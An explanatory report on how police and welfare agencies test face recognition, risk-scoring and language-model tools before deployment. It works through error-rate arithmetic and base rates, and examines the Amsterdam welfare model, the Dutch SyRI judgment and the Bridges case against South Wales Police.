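# What counts as adequate testing before public bodies deploy AI tools

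## What public bodies deploy and what a test can measure

Police forces, welfare agencies and immigration departments use software to help decide whom to stop, whose benefit claim to investigate and which application to look at closely. The public body that uses a tool on real cases is its deployer, and the company or team that builds and provides it is the supplier. The two are often different organisations. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) reported that a Northumbria University team counted 70 AI tools across the criminal justice system in England and Wales. Of these, 27 were live, around 34 were in pilots or trials, and more than half came from commercial vendors.

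At a minimum, a deployer must know roughly how often a tool will be wrong and whom its errors will affect before using it on real cases. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence* asks for "a robust assessment of algorithms before use" but does not specify whose data the assessment should use or what result would be good enough. Both depend partly on what the tool does.

### Three kinds of tool

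Face matching software turns a picture of a face into a numerical template and scores its similarity to templates on file. Live face matching compares passers-by on a camera feed in a public place with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and officers nearby decide what to do about an alert. Retrospective face matching takes an image of a suspect, for instance from CCTV or a doorbell camera, and searches for a match among photographs that police took of people on arrest. UK forces run over 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

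Risk scoring tools rank applicants by how likely their case is to contain a fault. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes one that Amsterdam built for welfare applications. The tool computed a score from 15 features of each applicant and sent everyone above 0.56 to an investigator. Nobody lost a benefit automatically, but the investigator could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

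Language models draft or summarise text. They might turn an interview transcript into a witness statement, or a long case file into two pages. The bodies that deploy these models have little role in building them. The College of Policing's *Getting started*, part of the guidance for police in England and Wales, notes that only large companies can afford to train large generative models, so a police force starts with a model that someone else has trained.

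### From the laboratory to the live case

The tests furthest from ordinary use are those a supplier runs in its own laboratory or enters at a public one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly runs large tests of face matching software. A good result shows that an algorithm can tell faces apart, but not how well it will work with a particular police force's cameras, street lighting and watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST that they had a high-performing algorithm. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* explains that they had it tested again to understand its performance in operational environments. The College of Policing's *Evolve* (2025) states that a force should always re-test a system on its own operational data, because "it is not sufficient to trust the data provided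 by the supplier".

A retrospective test runs the tool on stored cases whose outcomes are already known. It is cheap and hurts nobody, and testers can repeat it with as many settings as they like. The stored cases must be ones the tool did not learn from. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework for UK government testers, gives the example of a model that gets 99% right on its training data and 85% on other data. That gap is a warning sign that the model has probably memorised some of the answers.

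The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) is a careful example of a test on stored data. The laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, used video from five live police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, during which 401 recruits walked past the cameras at logged times. The testers ran a newer algorithm over the footage and, because they knew which recruits were in it, could count misses as well as false alerts. At one setting, the algorithm recognised 84% of the recruits' passes on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. All five days were bright and sunny, so the test did not measure performance in rain or at dusk. Testers of biometric systems call a test on stored data a technology evaluation, which ISO/IEC (2007) distinguishes from a scenario evaluation, where test subjects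 present themselves to the sensor in real time.

Casework is harder to test this way because the tester may not know the right answer, as they do with recruits on a pavement. The recorded answer in a welfare file (the label) is often an earlier official's judgment. Amsterdam took its labels from past investigations and admitted to Lighthouse Reports that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. A high score against such labels means that the tool agrees with past officials, who may have been wrong.

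In a shadow run, the tool processes current cases but its output affects no one. The College of Policing's *Data-driven technologies* calls on forces to run "alpha" tests on historical data and then "beta" tests in a real-world environment. The College's *Validation and verification* adds that, in the beta stage, the output must not affect members of the public and the force must lock the tool so that it cannot change during the test. A shadow run can reveal problems that tests on historical data miss, such as fields that staff no longer fill in or applicants who differ from those of three years ago. It also takes more work than it seems to, since somebody has to establish the right answer for every case. Amsterdam came close to this design when investigators re-examined recent applications that its model had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. If reviewers look only at flagged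 cases, they cannot count the misses, so they also need a sample of unflagged cases. A shadow run cannot show how officials will treat the output once it can affect decisions.

The deployer also needs a live pilot, meaning limited use on real cases in which the output has consequences. This is the first test in which an error can hurt somebody. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* (2025) tells forces to find out whether the officials who check the output "just accept the tool's predictions" or add their own judgment. Pilots can also expose gaps in the institution. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two tools in a large public education system, one estimating children's body measurements from photographs and the other analysing speech for signs of learning risk. Both worked well enough technically but stalled before broad use, partly because the education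 system still had to arrange where to refer the children they identified.

A pilot alone provides no comparison with the existing procedure. When Amsterdam let its model screen all incoming welfare applications for three months in 2023, the model fully replaced the old procedure, so the city could no longer compare the two. In a randomised comparison, evaluators randomly choose which cases, officials or offices get the tool and which carry on as before, so that on average the groups differ only in the tool. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* lists three ways to do this: randomise who gets access, randomise when they get it, or give everyone access and randomise who receives encouragement or training to use it. It also tells evaluators to record exactly what business as usual consists of before the tool is introduced.

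Such a trial is no more realistic than a good pilot, but it also estimates the difference the tool makes, in hours saved or decisions changed. The College of Policing calls it the most robust method but accepts that time, cost or other reforms introduced alongside the tool can rule it out. Because the trial measures the tool and staff together, a disappointing result does not by itself show whether the software failed or people used it badly. Finding out takes interviews and observation.

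Language models can go through all these stages, but testers cannot just mark a summary right or wrong. The College of Policing suggests giving the same transcript to the tool and to an officer who routinely does the job, then showing an expert the two versions in random order and asking which is better. The force should repeat this with transcripts of varying difficulty, and run the tool several times on the same text to see how consistent the output is. Preference is a weak measure on its own, because an expert may prefer a fluent statement that leaves out an awkward fact. The College therefore also lists groundedness, or how well the output matches the source material, which someone has to check line by line.

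### Counting errors

For tools that flag people, the arithmetic is more settled. Take an invented agency with 1,000 applicants, of whom 70 have sent in an application with a fault worth investigating and 930 have not. The share with the trait that the tool looks for is the base rate, here 7%. The tool gives each applicant a score and flags everyone above a chosen threshold. Suppose that it flags 70% of the faulty applications and 30% of the sound ones. There are then four groups of people:

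- 49 true positives, whose applications are faulty and whom the tool flags
- 21 false negatives, whose applications are faulty and whom the tool misses
- 279 false positives, whose applications are sound and whom the tool flags anyway
- 651 true negatives, whose applications are sound and whom the tool leaves alone

These counts give two error measures that people often confuse. The false positive rate is the share of sound applicants whom the tool flags: false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives), or 279 ÷ 930, which is 30%. An honest applicant would use this rate to estimate their chance of being investigated. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong: false positives ÷ (false positives + true positives), or 279 ÷ 328, which is 85%. Investigators at this agency should therefore expect to find nothing wrong in more than eight out of ten flagged files.

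Accuracy, the share of all cases that the tool gets right, is (49 + 651) ÷ 1,000, or 70%. A tool that flagged nobody would be 93% accurate. This is why the College of Policing tells forces not to use accuracy for tools that look for rare events.

All of these figures depend on the threshold as well as the tool. In the National Physical Laboratory test, raising the threshold from 45 to 63 cut false alerts from 48 to none, but it also cut the share of passes by watchlisted recruits that the algorithm recognised from 94% to 83%. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The College of Policing contrasts a miss that leaves someone at risk of death with a wrong flag that sends anti-burglary leaflets to one extra postcode.

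### The same tool with a different base rate

Now give the same tool, with the same threshold, to an agency where half the applications are faulty.

| Of 1,000 applicants | 7% faulty | 50% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and flagged | 49 | 350 |
| Faulty and missed | 21 | 150 |
| Sound and flagged | 279 | 150 |
| Sound and left alone | 651 | 350 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| False discovery rate | 85% | 30% |
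| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 70% |

The tool catches 70% of faulty cases and wrongly flags 30% of sound ones in both columns. Yet a flag is right 70% of the time in one agency and about 15% of the time in the other, simply because the second has so many more sound applicants to flag by mistake. In general, the share of flags that are right equals

(catch rate × base rate) ÷ (catch rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

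Most of this tool's flags are wrong when fewer than 30% of applications are faulty. If 7% are faulty, the supplier would have to cut the false positive rate from 30% to a little over 2% to make 70% of flags right while still catching the same faulty cases.

The two columns are plausible. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the cases in Amsterdam's training data were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of the people on welfare. The true share of faulty applications is unknown. A test on data like the training set can therefore produce a reassuring 30% for both error measures and hide the difference between them. Even the 15% is optimistic if the catch rate or the false positive rate gets worse on new applicants, which only a test on current cases can show.

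Even when the base rate is low, most of a tool's alerts can be correct if its false positive rate is low enough. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live face matching in 2024–25 were true, with a false positive rate of 0.0003%. Ten false alerts at that rate imply roughly three million scanned faces. Wanted people were a tiny fraction of them, yet only about one alert in 200 was wrong. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) suggests that forces keep false alerts to at most one per 1,000 people passing the camera in most scenarios. Over three million faces, that limit would allow about 3,000 false alerts, and with the same 2,067 true alerts, about six in ten alerts would be wrong.

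The London figures also leave out every wanted person who walked past without setting off an alert. A force can measure those misses only by "seeding", which means putting known people such as police staff on a test watchlist, sending them past the camera and counting how often the system picks them out.

### Impact assessments and the equality duty

An impact assessment is a written account, made before a tool is used, of its likely effects on equality, privacy or other rights. The College of Policing asks forces for one on equality and one on data protection, alongside a general risk assessment. The equality assessment reflects the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. The body has to think properly about how a tool may affect people of different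 races, sexes, ages and so on, and the courts decide how much thought is enough. This requires calculating the error measures separately for each group, though groups that come out equal on one measure can come out unequal on another. Some deployers elsewhere in Europe have skipped this step. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

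## Three views of how much evidence is enough

Few people defend using a tool on the public with no check, but there is disagreement about how much a deployer must know before the first real case, and who should find it out. One view is that a deployer can start once it has made reasonable enquiries, provided that officials review the output and somebody monitors the results. A second is that someone independent must measure the tool's errors first. Third, some critics object to certain uses however well the tool performs.

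### Start with safeguards and learn in use

The case for starting early comes mainly from the UK Home Office and senior police officers, who argue first that delay harms people. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests in a year as a direct result of live face matching, more than a quarter of them related to violence against women and girls, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). If a force spends another six months on testing, some suspects like these stay free for that time. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on face matching for UK police chiefs, called the technology a "game changer" in *We've got the potential to seriously enhance public safety through technology* (2024). Supporters also expect AI to save time on casework. New Statesman (2026) reported an estimate by the National Police Chiefs' Council that AI could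 do six million hours of police work a year, the equivalent of 3,000 officers.

The argument against delaying deployment depends on evidence that the tool works. An arrest count does not show how many of the people arrested the same officers would have found by other means, and New Statesman also reported an objection that a single live deployment ties up around 15 officers. Urgency does not always explain why tests are missing. Police have had a national tool for retrospective face matching since 2014, but the National Physical Laboratory independently tested it only in the year before the consultation.

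Supporters also point out that without a tool, a person makes the decision. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) present this argument fairly in *Against Predictive Optimization*, though they oppose many of the tools it defends. Advocates of prediction argue that officials are inconsistent, expensive and biased, and that a biased algorithm is easier to fix than a biased human. The Canary quoted Alex Murray, the national police lead for AI, as saying of live face matching and predictive policing that "there will be bias". He proposed reducing it as far as possible, then training officers to deal with what remains.

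That leaves a lot to the officer. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, backed live face matching "with a real police officer making the final decision a human one", alongside legal safeguards and independent oversight. But the fact that officials make mistakes too is also a reason to measure how both perform. Without those figures, nobody can say whether the tool or the official does worse, or whether officials do better with the tool than without it.

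The next argument is that laboratory tests cannot reproduce conditions on the street. The Home Office notes that the accuracy of a match varies with the quality of the image, the years between the two photographs and the size of the database. A force can learn how these factors combine in its own area only by running the system there. This is a good argument against relying on laboratory results, but it does not show that the first field test has to be on the public. A force can first put police staff on a test watchlist, and an agency can start with a shadow run.

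Murray has also defended learning by doing on practical grounds. Mason (2025), in *‘I called another chief constable’*, reported him saying that the best uses of AI had come from local forces, with others copying them. Murray warned that forces would continue to "do their own thing" if a national centre was too slow. A demanding national test that takes years could therefore leave forces using untested tools in the meantime. To avoid this, Gikay (2026), a law lecturer at Brunel University, suggests in *Response to the UK Government’s Consultation on New Legal Framework* putting the general rules and main safeguards in a statute and the details in secondary instruments, so that the framework stays agile.

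Finally, the legal equality duty requires only due regard, and no deployer can prove that a tool will never discriminate. The Home Office said in 2025 that "there is a legal framework within which facial recognition can be used now", though it wanted a more specific one before police used the technology at much greater scale. One issue in the Bridges case against South Wales Police was how far a force must go in checking its supplier's software for bias.

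The Home Office no longer fully holds this view. By 2025 it required independent bias tests of the face matching algorithms it funds. In November 2026 it promised to make clear that any technology used by law enforcement must be "rigorously and independently tested" for bias by age, gender and race. It also announced a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using a tool. People still disagree about how much other evidence a deployer needs. A bias test of an algorithm does not show whether officers spot its mistakes, or whether officers using the algorithm do better than the force did before.

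### Measure first, and have someone else do it

Advocates of independent testing argue that the supplier knows most about the tool but also has the most reason to praise it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what suppliers disclose when public bodies ask. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public-sector organisations, gives suppliers a form called a FactSheet, with 23 open-ended questions about a system's design, data and performance. The researchers scored 39 completed forms from 1 to 3, using a rubric by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit. They also interviewed 19 people who write or use the forms.

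Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results; 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score for training data; one supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Another claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Kuehnert and colleagues assessed such claims with a framework by Raji and co-authors, in which an evaluation consists of a dataset and a metric. Without the dataset, a reader cannot tell what the 90% refers to. Some suppliers answered the question about performance with a selling point, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time.

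The tools may still work well despite these gaps. The form is voluntary and often public, and suppliers worry about lawsuits and competitors, so they may tell a serious buyer more in private. Not every buyer wanted technical detail, either. One official told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product solved the problem. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms are useful for opening a conversation, which the buyer should follow with demonstrations, tests or third-party evaluation. A deployer that relies on the form alone will often have no error rate for the tool.

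Independent testers can find problems that neither the supplier nor the deployer has noticed or mentioned. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, examined a national system in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children for risk, using 280 variables from seven administrative sources. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that the model in practice detected poverty, and that it often scored kinds of children who were absent from its training data. Eticas delivered its audit report in March 2020, but the report has never been released. Eticas has a financial interest in recommending audits because it sells them, but that is not enough reason to dismiss a finding like this one.

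Britain has had a similar experience. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the national tool for retrospective face matching, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, said that the results shed light on "a concerning in-built bias". Forces had been searching with versions of this tool for over a decade. Webster (2026), the UK's commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, called for a "meaningful regulatory regime" in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, had proposed a legal framework for biometrics in 2025.

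The main reply to the first view is that monitoring detects only some errors, and only after they have affected somebody. If a camera fails to flag a wanted man who walks past, the records do not show the miss. A claimant who is investigated needlessly may never learn that a score triggered the investigation, and so has no reason to complain about the tool. Few complaints may therefore mean either that the tool is accurate or that its errors are hard to see, and monitoring alone cannot distinguish the two.

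### The evidence list

The bodies and researchers who want testing before use ask for different pieces of evidence. Together they ask for eight items, which this report calls the evidence list.

1. A purpose and a pass mark, fixed in advance. The deployer writes down what the tool is for and which results would rule it out, before anyone sees the results. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, offer questions for an even earlier stage, about whether the task suits prediction and whether the data are fit for it. The College of Policing's limit of one false alert per 1,000 passers-by is an example of a pass mark.

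2. Test data that resemble the cases to come. The College tells forces to re-test on their own operational data. Wang and colleagues describe what can happen otherwise. The Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for decisions about defendants awaiting trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the base rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. The risk thresholds are therefore far off there, and courts detain too many people.

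3. Error rates for each group, at the threshold in use. The Home Office now wants tests by age, gender and race. A force that tests at one threshold and operates at another has not measured the errors it will make.

4. A comparison with the existing process, as in the UK government's guidance on evaluation. Wang and colleagues cite a striking result for COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending and has access to 137 pieces of information about each defendant. It was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a simple formula with two inputs did almost as well.

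5. A shadow run, such as the College's "beta" test.

6. A live pilot with stopping rules. The College wants forces to check how officials treat the output. Since a pilot can hurt people, the deployer should decide beforehand which results would end it, as doctors do in many medical trials.

7. Independent checking and publication. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that "publication rather than regulation is what converts an audit into accountability". Of the three full audits on which they draw, only one is public.

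8. Retesting after any change. Police got an updated search algorithm for the national face matching tool in 2021. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that Home Office tests the next year found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives among women than among men. A force could not have read either result off a test of the old version.

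This is a lot to ask of a small council. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology who advised the Dutch equality body on fairness measures, says one can question whether an algorithm is the most efficient way to work, given the cost of developing it, running it and involving all the necessary experts. Deployers can share some of the testing. One laboratory can measure an algorithm's errors by group for every force that uses it at the same threshold, as long as the test images resemble the images those forces use. But each deployer has its own staff, caseload and existing procedure, so it has to do the comparison, the shadow run and the pilot itself or find a very similar body that has already done them.

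Even a complete set of evidence needs interpretation. Weerts gives the example of a hiring algorithm that selects more men than women. A fairness measure gives the size of the gap, but it cannot show whether the gap is justified or how it affects the women who lose out. Following her report, the Dutch equality body recommends that a legal expert, a data scientist and someone who knows the field examine such a tool together.

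### Uses that no test can justify

In *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, Amnesty International calls on all governments to ban the use of data on nationality and ethnicity in risk scoring that looks for crime or fraud suspects. The call followed the discovery that Dutch tax officials had given non-Dutch parents higher risk scores. A test of accuracy cannot answer Amnesty's objection to using such data. If nationality helped to predict which past claims officials had rejected, a retrospective test would count that in the tool's favour, but Amnesty would still say that the state may not treat people as more suspect because of their passports.

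Tools would still need testing under a ban of this kind. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found patterns of bias that continued after developers had removed protected characteristics from the training data, since other variables can stand in for them. To find such patterns, a tester needs to know which group each person belongs to. Amnesty's wording does not rule this out, because it concerns the use of the data in scoring. Amnesty also partly agrees with the advocates of testing. It wants a binding human rights impact assessment before use, and it wants governments to stop using self-learning algorithms, which soon differ from the versions that were tested, for decisions that significantly affect people's rights.

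Some critics of face matching object to the power it gives police, however accurate it is. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, calls the technology too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not". Better accuracy may even make this worry worse, because a camera that recognises everyone is better at tracking people. Few members of the British public go so far. In a survey of 3,920 adults, published by the Home Office, 8% called live face matching for crime never acceptable, and 1% said the same of retrospective face matching. But support depended on the purpose: 88% accepted live face matching to deal with terrorism and 56% to deal with antisocial behaviour. Police forces cannot use error rates to decide which of these purposes justify the intrusion.

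#### The argument against predicting individuals

Wang and colleagues make the broadest argument. They object to what they call predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend are the standard example. Face matching falls outside the definition because it doesn't predict the future. Amsterdam's welfare model is a borderline case because it learned from past investigators' conclusions. Wang and colleagues call that automating judgment and treat it separately, though they warn that a model trained on biased judgments will also be biased.

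They raise seven objections. A test could confirm or refute two of them. One is that tools are used on populations unlike those they learned from, and the other is that no method can predict social outcomes accurately. As an example of a disappointing tool, they cite one for predicting sepsis that Epic, a large American health software company, sold to hospitals. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but a later study found 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A hospital could have discovered this lower accuracy before relying on the tool by testing it on its own patients.

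The other objections can apply even when a tool tests well. One is that developers often predict a stand-in for what they care about. Pre-trial tools predict arrests because nobody can observe all crimes. Police arrest more people where they patrol more heavily, so a tool could predict arrests perfectly and still be wrong about who offends.

Even a correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. A judge who sets a higher bail because of a high risk score may make the defendant more likely to reoffend. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra help will do little if the student is moving to another city. Kleinberg and co-authors had argued that some policy problems need only a prediction, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have never come across a policy problem that simple. To learn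 whether the decisions do any good, a deployer has to run an experiment on the decisions themselves, and the outcomes may take years to appear.

The objection about fairness is partly arithmetic. In an invented example, a tool checks two groups of 1,000 claimants, with 100 faulty claims in the first group and 200 in the second. It catches 70% of the faulty claims in each group, and half of its flags in each group are right. In the first group, it wrongly flags 70 of 900 sound claims, or about 8%. In the second, it wrongly flags 140 of 800, or 17.5%. The groups are equal in the share of faulty claims caught and the share of flags that are right, but an honest member of the second group is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. As long as the base rates differ and the tool makes errors, no threshold can equalise those two measures and the rate of wrongly flagged sound claims. Somebody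 has to make a political decision about which kind of equality matters most.

The remaining two objections concern how people respond to the tool. Those who know how a score works can change their behaviour to improve it without changing what the score is supposed to measure. People also need a way to contest a wrong decision, with an explanation and access to their data, but providing this properly takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

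To see how widespread these problems are, Wang and colleagues went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely. They report at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight, but for many of the 56 combinations of example and objection, the evidence is only partial or circumstantial. The finding is also less conclusive because the researchers drew the objections from past controversies, so they were likely to find them again in prominent tools. Many of the objections also apply to officials. A judge who sets bail without a tool is still predicting from a limited set of past cases, with no better measure of crime. Wang and colleagues answer that they judge the tools by the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. A deployer that promised only a modest improvement, and demonstrated it in a trial, would avoid much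 of the criticism.

In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues call predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", so the developer and the deployer must justify a tool, and its critics need not prove harm. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they write instead that their concerns cause it "to fail on its own terms". They argue that the burden should be heavier when the decision is severe, imposes a penalty instead of offering an opportunity, and affects people who cannot go elsewhere. Welfare investigations and police stops meet all three conditions. If the justification fails, the alternatives include published rules that sort people into categories, and lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They accept that even a flawed tool may be legitimate if no alternative avoids the flaws without causing other serious harm.

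#### The SyRI judgment

In February 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a welfare fraud detection system, without ruling on how accurate the system was. Civil society groups and a trade union had brought the case. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains how SyRI worked. Public bodies pooled their records, which could cover 17 categories of data. A central bureau replaced names with codes, compared the records with a risk model, and restored the identities in suspicious cases before passing them to the ministry. The government kept the model secret but gave a few examples of what might count as a risk, such as a bank balance that rose sharply within a year.

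The court accepted that fighting welfare fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. But the European Convention on Human Rights requires the state to strike a fair balance between that aim and people's private lives. The court found the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to show that the state had struck that balance. Even the judges did not learn how the risk model worked, and the state had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or reported them as a risk. The court also saw a danger that SyRI would make links based on low income or an immigration background, and noted that the state had used it only in poor neighbourhoods. The state had not carried out a separate data protection impact assessment for each project.

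The judgment gives the third view limited support. It confirms that a tool can be unlawful for reasons other than its error rate, and excellent results from a secret test would have done little to make up for the secrecy. But van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius stress that the court ruled only on SyRI and might approve a similar system if the government were more open about it. That would leave room for fraud scoring with published evidence, which is much closer to the second view. Weerts also takes a middle position. By her account, Amnesty thinks the Dutch government has shown it cannot do this properly and might do better to stop. She agrees "to some extent", but adds that "if you really do it right, it should be possible in some cases".

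### Where the views part

Whether nationality may count against a claimant is a question of principle, and no trial will answer it. Much of the remaining disagreement turns on facts, and real cases bear on six points:

- Whether a public body may rely on its supplier's word that a tool is unbiased. The Bridges case put this question to the courts.
- Whether human review makes up for a faulty score, as Basu's argument assumes. The UK used a scoring tool with human review to sort visa applications.
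- Whether past decisions can show that a tool is right, when the officials who made them may have been wrong. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the test case.
- Whether good test results hold once a tool is in use. Amsterdam did much of what the evidence list asks for and then ran a live pilot.
- Which threshold a tester must examine, if forces can change the setting afterwards. The results for the UK's retrospective face matching tool bear directly on this.
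- What a live trial must show, and how many cases it needs before a deployer can trust the answer. Croydon's fixed cameras led to 173 arrests in a six-month pilot, and the Home Office cites a 10.5% fall in crime there against the previous year. Without a comparison area, that fall does not reveal how much the cameras contributed.

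## Whether a public body may rely on its supplier: the Bridges case

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner supported by the campaign group Liberty, went to court over South Wales Police's trial of live facial recognition. Part of his case concerned how much a force must find out for itself about software it buys. The Divisional Court, part of the High Court, rejected his claim on every ground in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (Haddon-Cave and Swift, 2019). Eleven months later, the Court of Appeal overturned that decision in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). It held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty because it had never checked the software for bias by race or sex, or had anyone else check it.

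### The trial and the equality assessment

South Wales Police led the national testing of live face matching. By April 2017 it had funding for a trial and an agreement to use NeoFace Watch, software made by the technology company NEC. The force used its live system, called AFR Locate (for "automated facial recognition"), about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. When the software reported a possible match, an officer compared the two pictures. If the officer agreed that they matched, colleagues nearby could stop the person. The system immediately deleted the facial data of everyone who did not set off an alert.

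On 21 December 2017, the force parked a van with cameras on Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff. The watchlists listed 919 people, including everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software reported ten possible matches, of which two were wrong, and the police made two arrests. Bridges said he came within about ten feet of the van and saw no warning sign. On 27 March 2018, he was protesting outside an arms fair when the force used the system again. This time the software correctly matched one person, a woman convicted over a false bomb report at the previous year's fair. It produced no false alerts, and the police made no arrests. The force could no longer check whether it had scanned Bridges on either day, but for practical reasons it accepted that it had.

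The force's evidence that it had considered equality was a form from April 2017 headed "Initial Assessment". *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument* (Squires, Wills and Goulding, 2020), which sets out Bridges's case for the appeal, quotes from the form. One question on the form was whether the system could affect people differently according to race or sex. The force answered no, because "AFR does not define race", and decided that it did not need a full assessment.

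That answer deals only with direct discrimination, such as using the cameras to pick out people of a particular race. Indirect discrimination happens when a body applies the same rule to everyone but the rule puts one group at a disadvantage. If the software mistook black women for people on the watchlist more often than it did white men, it would put black women at a disadvantage without "defining" anybody's race. Squires, Wills and Goulding argued for one side, but both sides agreed that the force had made no further equality assessment after April 2017.

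### Why the force won in 2019

Haddon-Cave and Swift found "an air of unreality" about the equality claim. They saw no specific reason for the force to have suspected its software in April 2017, and no firm evidence of bias even two years later. Bridges's expert, Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, told the court that bias was a feature of common face matching systems. An unbalanced set of training photographs is one cause. But Jain had not seen NEC's training data and could not comment on NeoFace Watch. He wrote that the force would find it difficult to confirm whether its technology was biased without knowing the data, and the judges replied that the opposite was also true.

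The judges also relied on human review, which they called "an important failsafe". The force took no step against anyone unless an officer had looked at the pictures and independently concluded that they matched. Jain had not said how far such a check could correct a biased program. Finally, the judges gave weight to the trial still being under way. The force was still reviewing its results for signs of unequal treatment, which the judges thought was the right approach for a trial.

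This is close to the argument for deploying early and learning from use. Its weakness is how it treats missing evidence. A force that never tests its software will never have firm evidence of bias, so on this reasoning it would be legally safer than a force that ran a test and got a worrying result.

### What the alert figures could not show

PC Dominic Edgell, one of the force's own officers, carried out its review. He went through the deployments after the Champions League final in June 2017 and up to June 2018, and sorted the alerts by sex.

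| | Alerts | True | False | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| All | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

Edgell attributed the worse result for women mainly to two women on the watchlist whose features were so generic that they matched many passers-by (the supplier calls such a person a "lamb"). He also looked at ethnicity, and the people who set off the alerts were recorded as white north European in 98% of the true alerts and 98.5% of the false ones. He concluded that he had seen "no bias based on either gender or ethnicity".

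The percentages in the table are false discovery rates, but an innocent person walking down Queen Street would care about the false positive rate. To calculate that rate for each group, Edgell needed to know how many people from each group had walked past, but the system had deleted that information.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. 98.5% of the 208 false alerts is 205, which leaves three. Suppose those three people were all from ethnic minorities and the cameras had scanned 100,000 faces in total.

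| Of 100,000 faces | If 5,000 are minority ethnic | If 1,000 are minority ethnic |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts among minority ethnic people | 3 of 5,000, or 0.06% | 3 of 1,000, or 0.30% |
| False alerts among white people | 205 of 95,000, or 0.22% | 205 of 99,000, or 0.21% |

Edgell's figures are the same for both crowds. Yet in the first, a white passer-by is more than three times as likely as a minority ethnic passer-by to set off a false alert, while in the second, the minority ethnic passer-by is nearly one and a half times as likely as the white passer-by to do so.

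The two rates would be equal if about 1.4% of the crowd were minority ethnic. Crowds in central Cardiff were probably more mixed than that, so the figures may even favour the software. But three alerts are too few to rely on, because the same software and crowds could have produced one or six by chance. The result also depends on who is on the watchlist. A passer-by sets off a false alert by resembling someone on it, so if nearly everyone on the list was white, minority ethnic passers-by might set off few false alerts even if the program was bad at telling them apart. The same program could do much worse with a more varied watchlist.

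The figures for women are also hard to interpret. Women set off 40% of the false alerts. If half the people scanned were women, an innocent woman was less likely than an innocent man to set off an alert, even though a larger share of the alerts for women were wrong. That share, 82%, might only mean that few wanted women walked past.

The Court of Appeal accepted that Edgell had used the wrong statistics for the question. It also accepted the force's point that the right ones could not be obtained from the deployments, because the data was deleted to protect people's privacy. But the judges said the software might still have a built-in bias, "which needs to be tested".

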